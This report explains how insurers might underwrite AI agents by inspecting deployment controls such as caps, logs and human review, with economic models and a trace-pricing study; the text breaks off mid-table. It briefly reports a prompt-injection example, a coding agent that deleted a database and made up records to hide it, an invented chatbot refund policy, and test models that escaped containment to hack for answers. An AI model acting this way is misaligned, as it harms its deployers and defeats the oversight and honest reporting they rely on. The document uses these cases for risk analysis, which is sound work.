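# What insurers can inspect in an AI deployment, and what stays inside the model

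## Why insurers look at the deployment and not the model

AI insurance pays for losses when an AI system makes a mistake, breaks down or is compromised by an attacker. The usual buyer is a business that uses such a system to answer customers, write software or sort documents. Before selling cover, an insurer underwrites the applicant, which means deciding whether to insure it, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter looking at a warehouse asks about sprinklers and wiring, but the industry has no settled list of questions for AI. It needs one soon, because the newest systems, called agents, go beyond writing text to place orders, move money and change files, often with nobody watching.

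One proposal is that insurers should inspect the controls a business has built around a model, rather than the model itself, and base the price of cover on those controls. An insurer can verify that a payment system refuses refunds above $100, because an inspector can try to send one. No insurer can verify a model's disposition, meaning how the model tends to act across situations, including those no one has tested. If the insurer instead bases the price on the applicant's word, the riskiest businesses find the cover cheap and buy the most of it (adverse selection), and businesses that have bought it have less reason to be careful (moral hazard).

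Insurers can also use controls to tell applicants apart, which they often cannot do by looking at the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at over 80% of the enterprise market for access to general-purpose models. Two retailers that rent the same model pose different risks if they let it do different things. The paper gives the example of two voice agents that handle financial advice and appear alike, except that only one has output filters and human oversight. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and the lead author works for a company that maintains a standard for certifying AI agents and sells AI cover. The argument still holds, because insurers cannot use a feature that applicants share to separate good risks from bad ones.

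A model that many policyholders share can cause losses for all of them at once. Insurers call the chance of such losses from a single cause accumulation risk, and an underwriter who studies controls one applicant at a time will not see it. Trout and colleagues do not fully accept the claim that insurers should look at the deployment and not the model. They want insurers to audit the controls and also to keep testing the whole system, including the model.

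### From a customer's message to a refund

A hypothetical online retailer of kitchen equipment uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The model is the trained program that reads and produces text. The model provider is the company that trained the model and sells access to it. The retailer is the deployer, the business that puts the AI system into use.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The retailer's software adds a page of standing instructions (the returns policy, when to offer a replacement) to the message and sends both to the provider's computers, where the model runs. The model's reply contains a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The retailer's software looks it up, using credentials the retailer issued to the agent, and sends the order record to the model. The model then produces a second request, to refund $38 to the card used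 for the purchase. The software passes this request to the payment system, which issues the refund.

The model never moves money itself. It produces text, and the retailer's ordinary software either acts on the text or does not. The deployment configuration, meaning the settings and procedures that a deployer puts around a model, operates between the model's text and the software's action.

The retailer can limit refunds in two ways. It can write "never refund more than $100" into the model's standing instructions. This is an instructed control, which is stated to the model in words and holds only if the model complies. The retailer can also set the payment system to reject anything larger. This is an enforced control, which software outside the model imposes whatever the model outputs. The five controls that matter most to an underwriter all come in both forms.

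| Control | What it is | Enforced | Instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission scope | The set of data, tools and actions that the agent's credentials allow it to use | The credentials open only the logged-in customer's orders, and refunds go only to the card that paid | "Do not look at other customers' orders" |
| Human review point | A step at which a person must approve an action or output before it takes effect | The payment system holds refunds above $100 until a member of staff releases them | "Ask a colleague about large refunds" |
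| Log | A record of what the system read, produced and did | The retailer's software writes every request and result to a file the agent cannot edit | "Summarise what you did" |
| Rate limit | A cap on how many actions, or how much money or data, the system can handle in a given time | The payment system stops the agent's refunds at $5,000 a day | "Do not give too many refunds" |
| Fallback procedure | What happens when the system fails or someone stops it: handover to a person, rollback, or restoring from backup | At the daily cap, the software cuts the agent off and sends open conversations to staff | "If something seems wrong, hand over to a person" |

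Suppose the model always makes the worst choice available to it. If the cap holds, bad refunds cost at most $5,000 a day. If somebody reads the log only on Mondays, a week can pass before anyone notices, so the maximum loss is $35,000. An underwriter can calculate these limits without knowing anything about the model, but can't calculate how often the agent will refund $38 to somebody who was owed nothing. Those refunds fall below every limit in the table. They are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains when the controls work as designed, and their number depends on the model and on how many customers try to get refunds they aren't owed.

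The difference between the two forms matters most under attack. In a prompt injection, someone puts text into material an AI system reads, and the text causes the system to follow that person's instructions. For example, a customer might attach a receipt with a line in small type that says a manager has approved refunds on every order this year. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the receipt together and may follow the wrong one, but the payment system never reads the receipt.

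Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two" for this danger. An agent should be allowed to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access non-public data, and communicate externally or make material internal changes. The refund agent does all three in a single conversation, so the retailer relies heavily on its payment limits and staff.

Controls that are only instructions to the agent can also fail without an attacker. Trout and colleagues list a case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit, told to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and made up about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. Read-only credentials would have made the instruction unnecessary. The made-up records are a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work.

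Enforced controls also have gaps, because most of them govern actions and an agent can do damage through what it says. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. The airline owed only 812 Canadian dollars, but a cap on payments would not have stopped the chatbot from making the promise. A company could have a person approve every message before it goes out, but that would take about as much work as having the person write the messages.

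### Why the model is out of reach

The retailer rents the model and cannot inspect its internals, and the retailer's insurer has even less access. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. The broker concluded that the market cannot evaluate the most advanced models at all, because their release is restricted and public benchmarks are saturated. The provider has little reason to help, since it bears little of the loss. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with a separate indemnity for intellectual property claims. A retailer that pays $6,000 a year can therefore recover at most $6,000 of what its agent gives away.

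Some insurers do examine the model when they have access to it. Munich Re covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. A tool like that has one job and an error rate that the insurer and the insured can agree on. The claim that a model's dispositions can't be checked applies to rented, general-purpose models.

Even with full access, a test covers only a sample of inputs. Suppose the refund agent fails badly in one conversation out of 50,000. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of seeing no such failure, while a retailer with a million conversations a year should expect about twenty. These figures assume that the test conversations resemble the real ones, but attackers choose their inputs and keep trying. Trout and colleagues note that refusals which hold on the first prompt often weaken by the tenth.

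A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI was testing models on a hacking benchmark in a sealed environment, with their safety guardrails switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy that was supposed to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers. They had treated the exercise as a test. One episode can't establish how often a model behaves well for an examiner and worse for a customer, but it does mean that a good score can reflect a model's grasp of the test more than its conduct at work. The episode also complicates the case for relying on enforced controls, because the proxy was one. Such a control is designed to hold whatever the model outputs, but a model with enough hacking skill may find a flaw in how it was built. A refund agent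 with narrow credentials is very different from the models in that test, but the underwriter should still ask who tested the payment system.

A provider can also change its model at any point during an insurance policy, which commonly runs for a year. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a workforce, where employees fall for tricks too but don't all change at once. They also report that the length of task an agent can finish alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold over a one-year policy.

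Controls also change. The retailer can raise the $100 limit in a minute, and Trout and colleagues expect a policyholder's risk to shift materially before renewal for this kind of reason. But the retailer can promise its insurer not to raise the limit, and its records will show whether it kept that promise, whereas it cannot promise anything about the provider's next release.

The first half of the claim holds fairly well for rented models, although models differ measurably under identical controls, which is a reason to keep testing them. The second half is that an insurer can verify the controls. An inspector could do this, but most insurers don't yet. According to CSIS, insurers cannot currently see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers report exist. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that insurers collect little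 data on AI use during underwriting.

Insurers will not close the gap by borrowing the checklist from cyber insurance. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence on AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that login checks, software patches and malware detection cannot establish whether an authorised AI decision is "accurate, appropriate or within authority". The refund agent has a valid login, so a login check would not detect a refund it should not have issued.

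### Boilers and wiring

Insurers have covered dangerous new machinery before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection together with cover. When electrical equipment brought new fire hazards, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to write standards and to test and certify products against them. Inspectors checked installations against written rules and did not have to predict which buildings would burn. Trout and colleagues point out that no law required the laboratory's mark, but it became the working test of whether equipment was insurable. This precedent supports using written rules and inspectors. It gives weaker support for not examining the model itself, since boiler inspectors climbed inside the boiler and Underwriters Laboratories tested the appliances directly. An AI system may also change within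 months of passing an inspection, which a boiler did not.

### The market in late 2026

Most AI cover in force today is unintentional, provided by older policies whose wording doesn't exclude AI losses. Lawyers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced as of March 2026. This exposure is spread across many kinds of policy. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide for policyholders, suggests that cyber or property insurance might cover a failed logistics platform, and that directors' and officers' insurance might cover a regulator's inquiry into exaggerated claims about AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the position to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when property and casualty insurers discovered that they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. They responded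 with exclusions, and a market in dedicated cyber policies then developed.

In January 2026, optional AI exclusions became available for commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for injury and damage to third parties. They came from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts the forms most American insurers build on. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of the three forms. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

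Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". The refund agent clearly qualifies. The exclusion doesn't change the retailer's cover for a refund paid to a cheat, because that is a purely financial loss, which general liability already didn't cover. But if the agent explains how to mend a cracked kettle and somebody gets scalded, CG 40 47 removes cover for the injury because it arose out of generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, warns that even a builder who used AI only for a single estimate could find a later claim on the whole project excluded.

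The number of policies that carry these clauses is unknown. Rosanes reports 4,078 state-level exclusion records up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force, but a record is a regulatory filing, not a policy. Estimates of how often regulators approve exclusions vary. CSIS repeats a press report that regulators approved more than 80% of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the Big "I", the trade association of independent insurance agents, reports that regulators approved over 41% of filings made by late April and refused under 1%. Much of the difference may be filings that were still awaiting a decision. Insurers may also not use an exclusion after it is approved. AIG, for example, secured permission for one and said it had no plans to apply it.

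Some wording goes further than the standard forms. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and in July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). According to the Big "I" article, analysts of the filings expect insurers to write some blanket exclusions and others that restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check.

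Insurers sell small amounts of explicit AI cover. Armilla AI sells policies for hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and underperformance, with limits up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author, offers cover up to $50 million. The insurer CFC added explicit AI wording across seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL's AI endorsement, on the market since October 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not users of third-party services, so it would exclude the kitchen retailer.

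Trout and colleagues want insurers to exclude losses from failures of the provider's model, such as hallucinations and outages, because no single deployer can control these failures and they could affect thousands of policyholders at once. The contract would then separate the deployment from the model, covering the retailer for losses caused by its own settings but not for those caused by the model. This exclusion would be hard to apply. If the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong person, the model may have hallucinated an approval and somebody may also have set the refund limit too high. Trout and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to tell a model failure from a configuration error without proper logs.

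## Theory and simulation: which losses controls can limit

An insurer that wants a retailer to keep its refund cap switched on can charge less for cover while the cap is in force. Two 1979 papers, by the economists Steven Shavell and Bengt Holmström, explain when such a contract works. Their results support pricing cover on verified controls. But they concern what makes a policyholder careful, and a careful retailer can still lose a lot of money if the model it rents makes many mistakes.

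### Care that an insurer can see

The amount of moral hazard that insurance creates depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) analysed insurers that can observe a policyholder's care separately from insurers that cannot. Care means anything the policyholder does to make a loss less likely or smaller. Two decades later, Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* illustrated the difference with a party that has a 10% chance of owing $100,000. A precaution costing $1,000 would lower the chance to 7%, reducing the expected liability by $3,000.

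An insurer that can observe the precaution charges $10,000 for full cover without it and $7,000 with it. The business spends $1,000 on the precaution to save $3,000 in premium, and bears no risk. If the insurer can't observe the precaution, full cover costs $10,000 either way, so the business has no reason to take it. The business does better to buy only $60,000 of cover. It then bears $40,000 of any loss itself, so the precaution saves it $1,200 on average, more than the $1,000 it costs. The insurer can work this out, so it charges $4,200, which is 7% of $60,000.

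The same figures can be used to calculate what inspection is worth. Shavell assumes the business has $150,000 and represents its dislike of risk with a standard formula, the square root of wealth. With $60,000 of cover, the business is as well off as if it had $141,790 for certain. If the insurer could see the precaution, full cover would leave the business with $142,000. Inspection is therefore worth at most $210 to this business, so a $500 inspection isn't worth buying. Most of the benefit comes from the precaution itself, which the business will also take without inspection if it has to bear part of the loss.

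An insurer can easily see a refund cap, but other kinds of care are hidden from it. Parra and Winter (2023) point out in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that a car insurance policy does not specify how attentive the driver must be. Similarly, an insurer can require a person to approve every large refund but can't easily check whether that person read the request.

The insurer doesn't have to inspect every applicant in advance. Shavell's 1979 analysis covers an insurer that checks only after a claim and refuses to pay if a precaution named in the policy was missing. This gives the policyholder the same incentive to take the precaution as an advance inspection would, and the insurer inspects only the few businesses that claim. Checking after a claim suits AI deployments well, because the retailer's software can record the cap's setting at every refund. But a retailer that kept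 its cap on and lost the log might be unable to prove the cap was on, and would then bear the whole loss.

Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) conclude that the usual results about efficient markets survive when people can influence the events they insure against, so long as their precautions are observable. The result also depends on businesses being able to pay for the harm they cause. A retailer with $50,000 of assets has little reason to prevent the last $950,000 of a $1 million injury. Shavell argues that compulsory insurance can make such businesses more careful when insurers monitor them, and that a ban on insurance can do so when insurers don't. The case for using AI insurance to make deployers careful therefore depends on inspections, which the CSIS paper found insurers mostly do not yet carry out.

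### When an imperfect signal belongs in the contract

Certificates, test results and logs are all imperfect signals of care. Holmström's informativeness principle, which a summary from the Nobel Prize (2018) credits with stating precisely how pay should depend on information about performance, covers them too. A signal belongs in the contract if it reveals something about the policyholder's care that the loss itself does not. Parra and Winter give the condition that the best insurance contract must meet for every possible outcome:

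u′(W) × (1 + μ × p′/p) = λ

W is the policyholder's wealth after the premium, the loss and the insurer's payment, and u′(W) is the value to the policyholder of one more dollar. p is the probability of the outcome, and p′ is how fast it changes as the policyholder takes more care. μ measures how far the need to encourage care constrains the contract, and λ is the same for every outcome. If μ is zero, u′(W) must be the same for every outcome, so the policyholder is fully insured and ends up equally wealthy whatever happens. An outcome that care makes less likely has a negative p′, so if μ is positive, u′(W) must be higher for that outcome, which means the policyholder must end up poorer.

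Suppose the insurer also sees a signal, such as whether the cap was on, so that each outcome combines a loss and a signal. If p′/p differs between "loss with cap on" and "the same loss with cap off", the payment should differ too. If the ratio is the same, basing the payment on the signal only exposes the policyholder to more risk.

Parra and Winter use an example with four possible losses to show that the policyholder's share of a loss should depend on how strongly it indicates carelessness, not on its size. A careless policyholder loses 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 10% and 40%. For a careful policyholder, the probabilities are 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. The best contract makes the policyholder bear more of a loss of 2 than of a loss of 3, because a loss of 2 is the stronger sign of carelessness.

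The principle also shows how much weight to give a control. Suppose careful retailers have their cap on for 99% of days and careless ones for 60%. Finding the cap off is strong evidence of carelessness, because it is 40 times as likely with a careless retailer as with a careful one. Finding it on is only 1.65 times as likely with a careful retailer. The contract should therefore penalise a missing cap heavily and reward a working one only slightly. An outage at the model provider is not evidence of how careful the retailer is, so there is no need to make the retailer bear the loss as an incentive, although an insurer may still exclude outages because they could cause many claims at once. Whether the retailer's fallback procedure worked during the outage is some evidence of its care.

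Holmström's principle leaves out the cost of collecting a signal and of arguing about it in court. It also concerns incentives, not the general level of the premium, which should reflect anything that predicts losses. So although moral hazard is a good reason to inspect controls, insurers should also consider the model when setting premiums. The retailer's bills show which model it rents. If one model makes ten times as many errors as another, an insurer should charge more for it even when the retailers using them are equally careful.

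### Rarer losses and smaller losses

Burglar alarms make thefts rarer, while sprinklers make fires less costly without preventing them. Parra and Winter show that insurers should encourage these precautions with opposite contracts. When care that the insurer can't observe changes only how often losses happen, the best policy has a deductible, a fixed amount that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays the rest. Holmström proved this in 1979. When such care changes only the size of losses, the best policy pays small losses in full and leaves the policyholder with part of the large ones. Parra and Winter acknowledge that insurers don't sell policies like that, and draw the more modest lesson that a deductible gives the policyholder little reason to keep a large loss from growing.

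A rate limit reduces the loss from mistakes without making them rarer, just as a sprinkler limits fire damage. A log that somebody reads and a fallback procedure do the same. Better standing instructions, more testing, a more accurate model and a human review point that stops bad refunds before they go out all make losses less likely, as a burglar alarm does. Narrow credentials can do both, by preventing some losses and shrinking others.

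This suggests a fairly simple policy for the retailer. The policy would require the daily cap, which the insurer can see, and use a deductible to encourage effort the insurer can't see, such as testing the instructions. The deductible would also keep very small claims away from the insurer, because investigating an $80 refund could easily cost more than $80. With a deductible of $1,000 per claim, the retailer would bear all of its ordinary refund errors. The insurer would pay mainly for the rarer, larger losses that controls are better at limiting, so controls can limit a much larger share of the insurer's losses than of the retailer's.

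### The refund agent in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The retailer's agent handles 1,000 refund conversations a day and mistakenly overpays by $80 in 0.5% of them, so the retailer loses $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. With a model that had a tenth of the error rate, it would lose $40 a day, or $14,600 a year.

On an ordinary day, the payment system's $5,000 daily cap has no effect, because the agent makes about five overpayments and it would take 63 to exceed the cap. The cap limits losses when something unusual happens, such as an attacker finding a message that gets an $80 overpayment in every conversation. Without the cap, the retailer would lose $80,000 a day, or $240,000 if nobody noticed for three days. With it, the retailer would lose at most $15,000 over the same period, whichever model the agent uses.

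Suppose an attack like this has a 25% chance of happening in any year. The table adds the average yearly cost of attacks to the cost of ordinary errors.

| Model and cap | Average loss per year | Loss in a three-day attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no cap | $206,000 | $240,000 |
| Original model, $5,000 cap | $149,750 | $15,000 |
| More accurate model, no cap | $74,600 | $240,000 |
| More accurate model, $5,000 cap | $18,350 | $15,000 |

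The cap reduces the attack loss by 94% and the original model's average loss by 27%. The more accurate model reduces the average loss by 64% without a cap, but does not reduce the attack loss. The reductions in average loss depend on the assumed 25% annual chance of an attack. That chance would have to reach 61% before attacks cost the uncapped retailer as much, on average, as the original model's everyday errors. The table also assumes that the attack succeeds equally often against both models, though it may succeed less often against the more accurate one.

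The retailer can't keep lowering the cap, because honest refunds count toward it too. If customers are owed $3,000 on a typical day, a $2,000 cap would send a third of that amount to staff, and the retailer would be paying them to do work it bought the agent to do.

These figures exclude liability for what the agent tells people. If one conversation in a million leads to a $200,000 injury claim, for example because the agent said a cracked kettle was safe to use, the average cost is $73,000 a year. That is about four times the total in the table's last row, and the payment system can't prevent any of it. This kind of loss seems to be growing. Trout and colleagues report that the worst incidents went from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

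### Why a shared model defeats pooling

A large pool of policies usually makes an insurer's losses predictable, because when one policyholder has a bad year, most of the others don't. Pooling stops working when many policyholders rent the same model.

Suppose an insurer has N policies, each with its own independent losses of variance v. The shared model fails in a given year with probability q, and a failure adds D to the loss on every policy. Let Z be 1 in a year when the model fails and 0 otherwise. The average loss per policy is the average of the policyholders' own losses plus D × Z.

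The variance of the average of N independent losses is v/N, which shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. Z does not shrink, because every policy shares it. Its mean is q, and since Z² equals Z, the mean of Z² is also q. The variance of Z is therefore q − q², or q(1−q), and multiplying Z by D multiplies the variance by D². If the common failure is independent of the policyholders' own losses, the variance of the average loss is:

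v/N + q(1−q)D²

As N grows, this variance tends to q(1−q)D². With q = 2% and D = $100,000, the standard deviation stays at $14,000 per policy however many policies the insurer sells. By comparison, if each policyholder's own losses have a standard deviation of $50,000, pooling 10,000 policies reduces their contribution to the standard deviation per policy to $500.

If caps reduce D to $10,000, the standard deviation falls to $1,400. With 10,000 policies, the cost of a common failure falls from $1 billion to $100 million. An insurer can get this reduction without knowing why the model fails. But the fair premium across the pool also falls, from $20 million a year to $2 million. Caps therefore reduce the capital the insurer needs but don't make the risk easier to pool, because a single common failure costs fifty years of premiums with or without them.

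Spreading policies across providers helps less than caps do. If the insurer divides its policies equally among three providers whose models fail independently, the standard deviation falls from $14,000 to about $8,100. Three providers already hold most of the market, so insurers can't spread their policies much further. Caps also have limits, even for failures that involve payments. If thousands of retailers use the same payment software, a flaw in it could disable all their caps at once and bring D back to $100,000.

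Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, derive the same limit. They also show that if an insurer's assets per policy are less than the average loss per policy in a year when the shared model fails, its chance of being unable to pay is at least q in a large pool, and selling more policies doesn't reduce it. They conclude that insurers need coverage limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support for this part of the risk, however well they price the rest.

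### Pricing an agent by its actions

Xu and colleagues built a simulated insurer that prices each job an agent does. It insures individual episodes, each consisting of a customer, a task and a trace, which is the step-by-step record of the agent's tool calls and messages. The price therefore varies with the customer and the task even when the model is the same.

Their software sorts each action into a class, such as read, write, delete or financial, and gives it five scores.

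| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo: 0 for reading a file, 0.90 for a completed payment, 1 for a permanent deletion |
| Blast radius | How many files, records, services or outside parties the action affects |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the agent is, judged where possible by whether repeated runs agree |
| Timing | Where in the task the action comes, and so whether anyone can still catch an error |
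| Attribution | How clearly the evidence would show that the agent caused a loss |

The risk of an action is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four scores. Reading has zero irreversibility, so its risk is always zero. This scoring suits accidents better than leaks, since an agent that reads the wrong customer's file may already have breached the customer's privacy. The score for an episode combines the average action (60%) with the worst ones (40%), and a formula converts it into a probability of failure. The simulated insurer multiplies this probability by the likely loss, after subtracting the deductible and applying the policy limit. It then discounts the result for claims that would be hard to attribute to the agent.

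The discount has the odd effect that better logs raise the premium, because they make losses easier to attribute and so increase the expected claim. Harm from advice gets a lower attribution score, which reduces the insurer's expected cost but not the harm to the customer.

In one worked case, a coding agent repairs date-reading software and then runs a migration, a bulk change, on a live database. Its first six actions only read files and score zero. The repair scores 0.081 and the migration 0.621. The estimated chance of failure rises from 5.9% to 22.6% at the migration. With $29,200 at stake, the final expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324 because the insurer adds a charge for severe outcomes. A rule that triggers intervention when the chance of failure exceeds 15% and the action is hard to undo would catch the migration before it ran.

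This result depends on how many actions count as the "worst" part of the score. Xu and colleagues use only the single worst action here, but elsewhere they average the worst fifth, which would be two of the ten actions in this case. Averaging those two gives a failure probability of about 13%, and the agent would run the migration without anyone checking.

#### When to intervene

As a general rule, an insurer should require human review when the expected reduction in claims is at least the extra cost of the review. Xu and colleagues assume that a customer support review costs $45. Reviewing one of the retailer's $80 refunds, with a 0.5% chance of error, would save at most 40 cents on average. At that error rate, a refund would have to reach $9,000 before the review paid for itself. The retailer's $100 threshold makes sense only if its reviews are much cheaper or its large refunds are much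 more likely to be wrong.

The rule assesses each episode separately, so a thousand fraudulent $80 refunds could all pass. Xu and colleagues say that adding up risk across sessions would need a separate calibration. A daily cap applies to the total automatically, so an insurer would want one even if it fully adopted their method.

Their proposed contract also makes controls a condition of coverage. For example, the insurer would pay claims for prompt injection only if the policyholder had followed specified procedures for checking inputs. This applies Shavell's idea of inspection after a claim to an AI agent.

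#### Why the agent needs a bounded role

Xu and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. The reason is in their main theorem, which compares pricing based on traces with charging every user of a product the same price. The advantage of using traces is at least the value of the extra information minus an error term. This error grows with the number of features the insurer must track (d) and shrinks with the number of past episodes (n), roughly as √(d log n / n).

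For an agent with a defined role, d is at most the number of features per action times the length of the longest permitted trace. With five scores per action and a limit of 20 actions, d is at most 100. An agent that may do anything has no such maximum, so the insurer can't say how much history would be enough. Permission scopes therefore make an agent easier to price as well as less dangerous.

Payment caps also help with pricing. The amount of history an insurer needs grows with the fourth power of the largest possible claim. Halving that claim would cut the history needed to a sixteenth if the extra information stayed equally valuable, but a lower cap would usually make that information less valuable too.

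The theorem assumes that episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. A model update can break both assumptions, because it changes every later episode at once. An insurer with two years of refund traces may have only a few weeks of traces from the retailer's current model. Xu and colleagues recommend that major upgrades trigger a new underwriting decision, which lets the insurer revise the contract but still leaves it with little data on the new model.

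### How far to trust the results

The paper's largest improvement is in pricing. Across 25,000 simulated episodes, a single premium for all users of a product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while trace-based premiums differed by $569. The single premium overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, so they left the pool and the premium rose for those who stayed.

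This test was much easier than a real insurer's job. The simulator gave each episode a true probability of failure and generated the action scores mostly by adding small random errors to it, so the pricing method had to recover a number that was already in its inputs. The single premium was also a weak baseline, because the simulation set the average claim at $501,000 for financial work and $4,100 for documents.

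The trace-based model did less well on real traces. On 5,000 recorded attempts at coding tasks from a collection called SWE-smith, it ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical model that used only which tools the agent had called did so 65.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues prefer their own scores because a customer or claims adjuster can see the reasons for them. That is a fair argument for using the scores in a contract, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

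Xu and colleagues used 1,000 of the SWE-smith traces to measure tail loss, the average of the worst 5% of losses, under several policies. Accurate premiums alone didn't change it, since a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. The paper's rule for reviewing actions reduced tail loss by 72%, to $3,069, and intervened in 18.8% of episodes. A simpler rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool left a tail loss of $5,018 and intervened in 25.7% of episodes. These figures imply a tail loss of about $11,000 with no controls, so the simpler rule reduced it by about 54%.

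This test used real agent actions but assumed losses. Xu and colleagues assigned each trace to a type of customer with assumed assets, such as $35,000 for a software company and $250,000 for a financial business. They also assumed how much of a loss each intervention would prevent. Their rule selected the episodes where the assumed saving exceeded the assumed cost. They used the same assumptions to calculate how much the rule saved, so a large reduction in losses was close to guaranteed. No reviewer checked the traces for errors, and no insurer supplied claims data.

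Experts checked the labels on 300 traces and accepted 295 unchanged. The second expert reviewed labels that were already filled in, which makes agreement easier than labelling from scratch. The reviewers gave a full "yes" for only 53.7% of traces when asked whether the reasoning behind the estimated loss was sound, and a partial "yes" for the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses. They also matched 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents to at least one of their loss categories, which shows that the categories are broad but not how often agents cause such losses.

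The scores may also work poorly for an agent like the retailer's. In a small test on customer service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the relationship between action and failure could reverse. A coding agent that takes many risky actions is more likely to fail, but a customer service agent may fail because company policy stops it from acting. An insurer that applied the coding formula to refund agents could give its lowest premiums to the ones that fail most.

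The study is still useful for comparing policies, which is how Xu and colleagues ask readers to use it. They applied the review rule and the dangerous-tool rule to the same assumed losses, so the comparison is more reliable than either dollar figure. It suggests that insurers should ask how much an action could cost the particular customer, as well as whether the tool is dangerous. The researchers also varied the assumptions 500 times to test how sensitive the comparison was, but they don't present this as proof that it would hold with real claims.

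The simulations also show that controls do not always make more deployments worth insuring. When Xu and colleagues assumed that capital for severe losses was expensive, the best controls raised the share of simulated episodes worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5%. Under the same assumption, the share of real coding traces worth insuring rose from 83.6% to 83.9%. When they assumed that this capital cost nothing, controls reduced the share in both sets, because reviews cost more than they saved. An insurer could run the same comparison with its own claims in place of the assumed losses, but it would first have to measure how many errors its customers' reviewers catch.

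## What underwriters and certifiers check

An insurer normally begins with an application form. The industry has no standard form for AI agents, and Trout and colleagues recommend that two trade bodies, ACORD and the Lloyd's Market Association, write one. They also list questions an underwriter might ask, many of them about the five controls. The retailer's refund agent is an example of what useful answers would look like.

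| Control | Questions for the applicant | A useful answer from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission scope | Does the agent recommend actions or execute them? What do its access controls allow? | It issues refunds itself, but only to the card that paid |
| Human review point | How much human oversight is there? How often do reviewers override the agent? | Staff approve refunds above $100 and reject 4% of them |
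| Log | Which tools record what the agent does? Are there test logs, incident logs and reports of near misses? | A year of requests and results, with a list of incidents |
| Rate limit | What limits apply to the agent's activity? | $5,000 of refunds a day |
| Fallback procedure | What happens when the agent fails? What evidence shows that rollback works? | Open conversations go to staff, who last practised this in March |

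Other questions are about the agent's job: whether it deals with customers, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its task is. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent that trades for a brokerage could cause far larger losses than one that summarises documents inside a law firm.

Trout and colleagues also think questions about staff are among the most valuable. An underwriter should find out who is responsible for AI risk, what powers and track record that person has, and whether they can explain basic safeguards such as the rule of two. The insurer can't watch the retailer test new instructions, but it could find out in a short call whether anyone there knows how.

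The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) gives a more numerical list in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has four AIUC employees among its authors, including the lead author. The list in the filing includes the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, the sensitivity of the records it can reach, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. An underwriter needs figures like these to calculate a maximum loss, such as the retailer's $35,000. A form that asked only whether the applicant had a rate limit would not distinguish this retailer from one with a cap of $5 million.

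### How much each check proves

Applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly, because they misunderstand the questions or lie, and even a correct answer describes only one day in the year. Insurers can get better evidence in four other ways. The table ranks questionnaires and these four methods by how much each proves about the retailer's daily cap.

| Way of checking | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
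|---|---|---|
| The applicant's statement | Somebody at the retailer believes, or claims, that the cap exists | Whether it does |
| Document audit | The retailer has a written policy on refund limits, and a manager approved it | Whether the payment system follows the policy |
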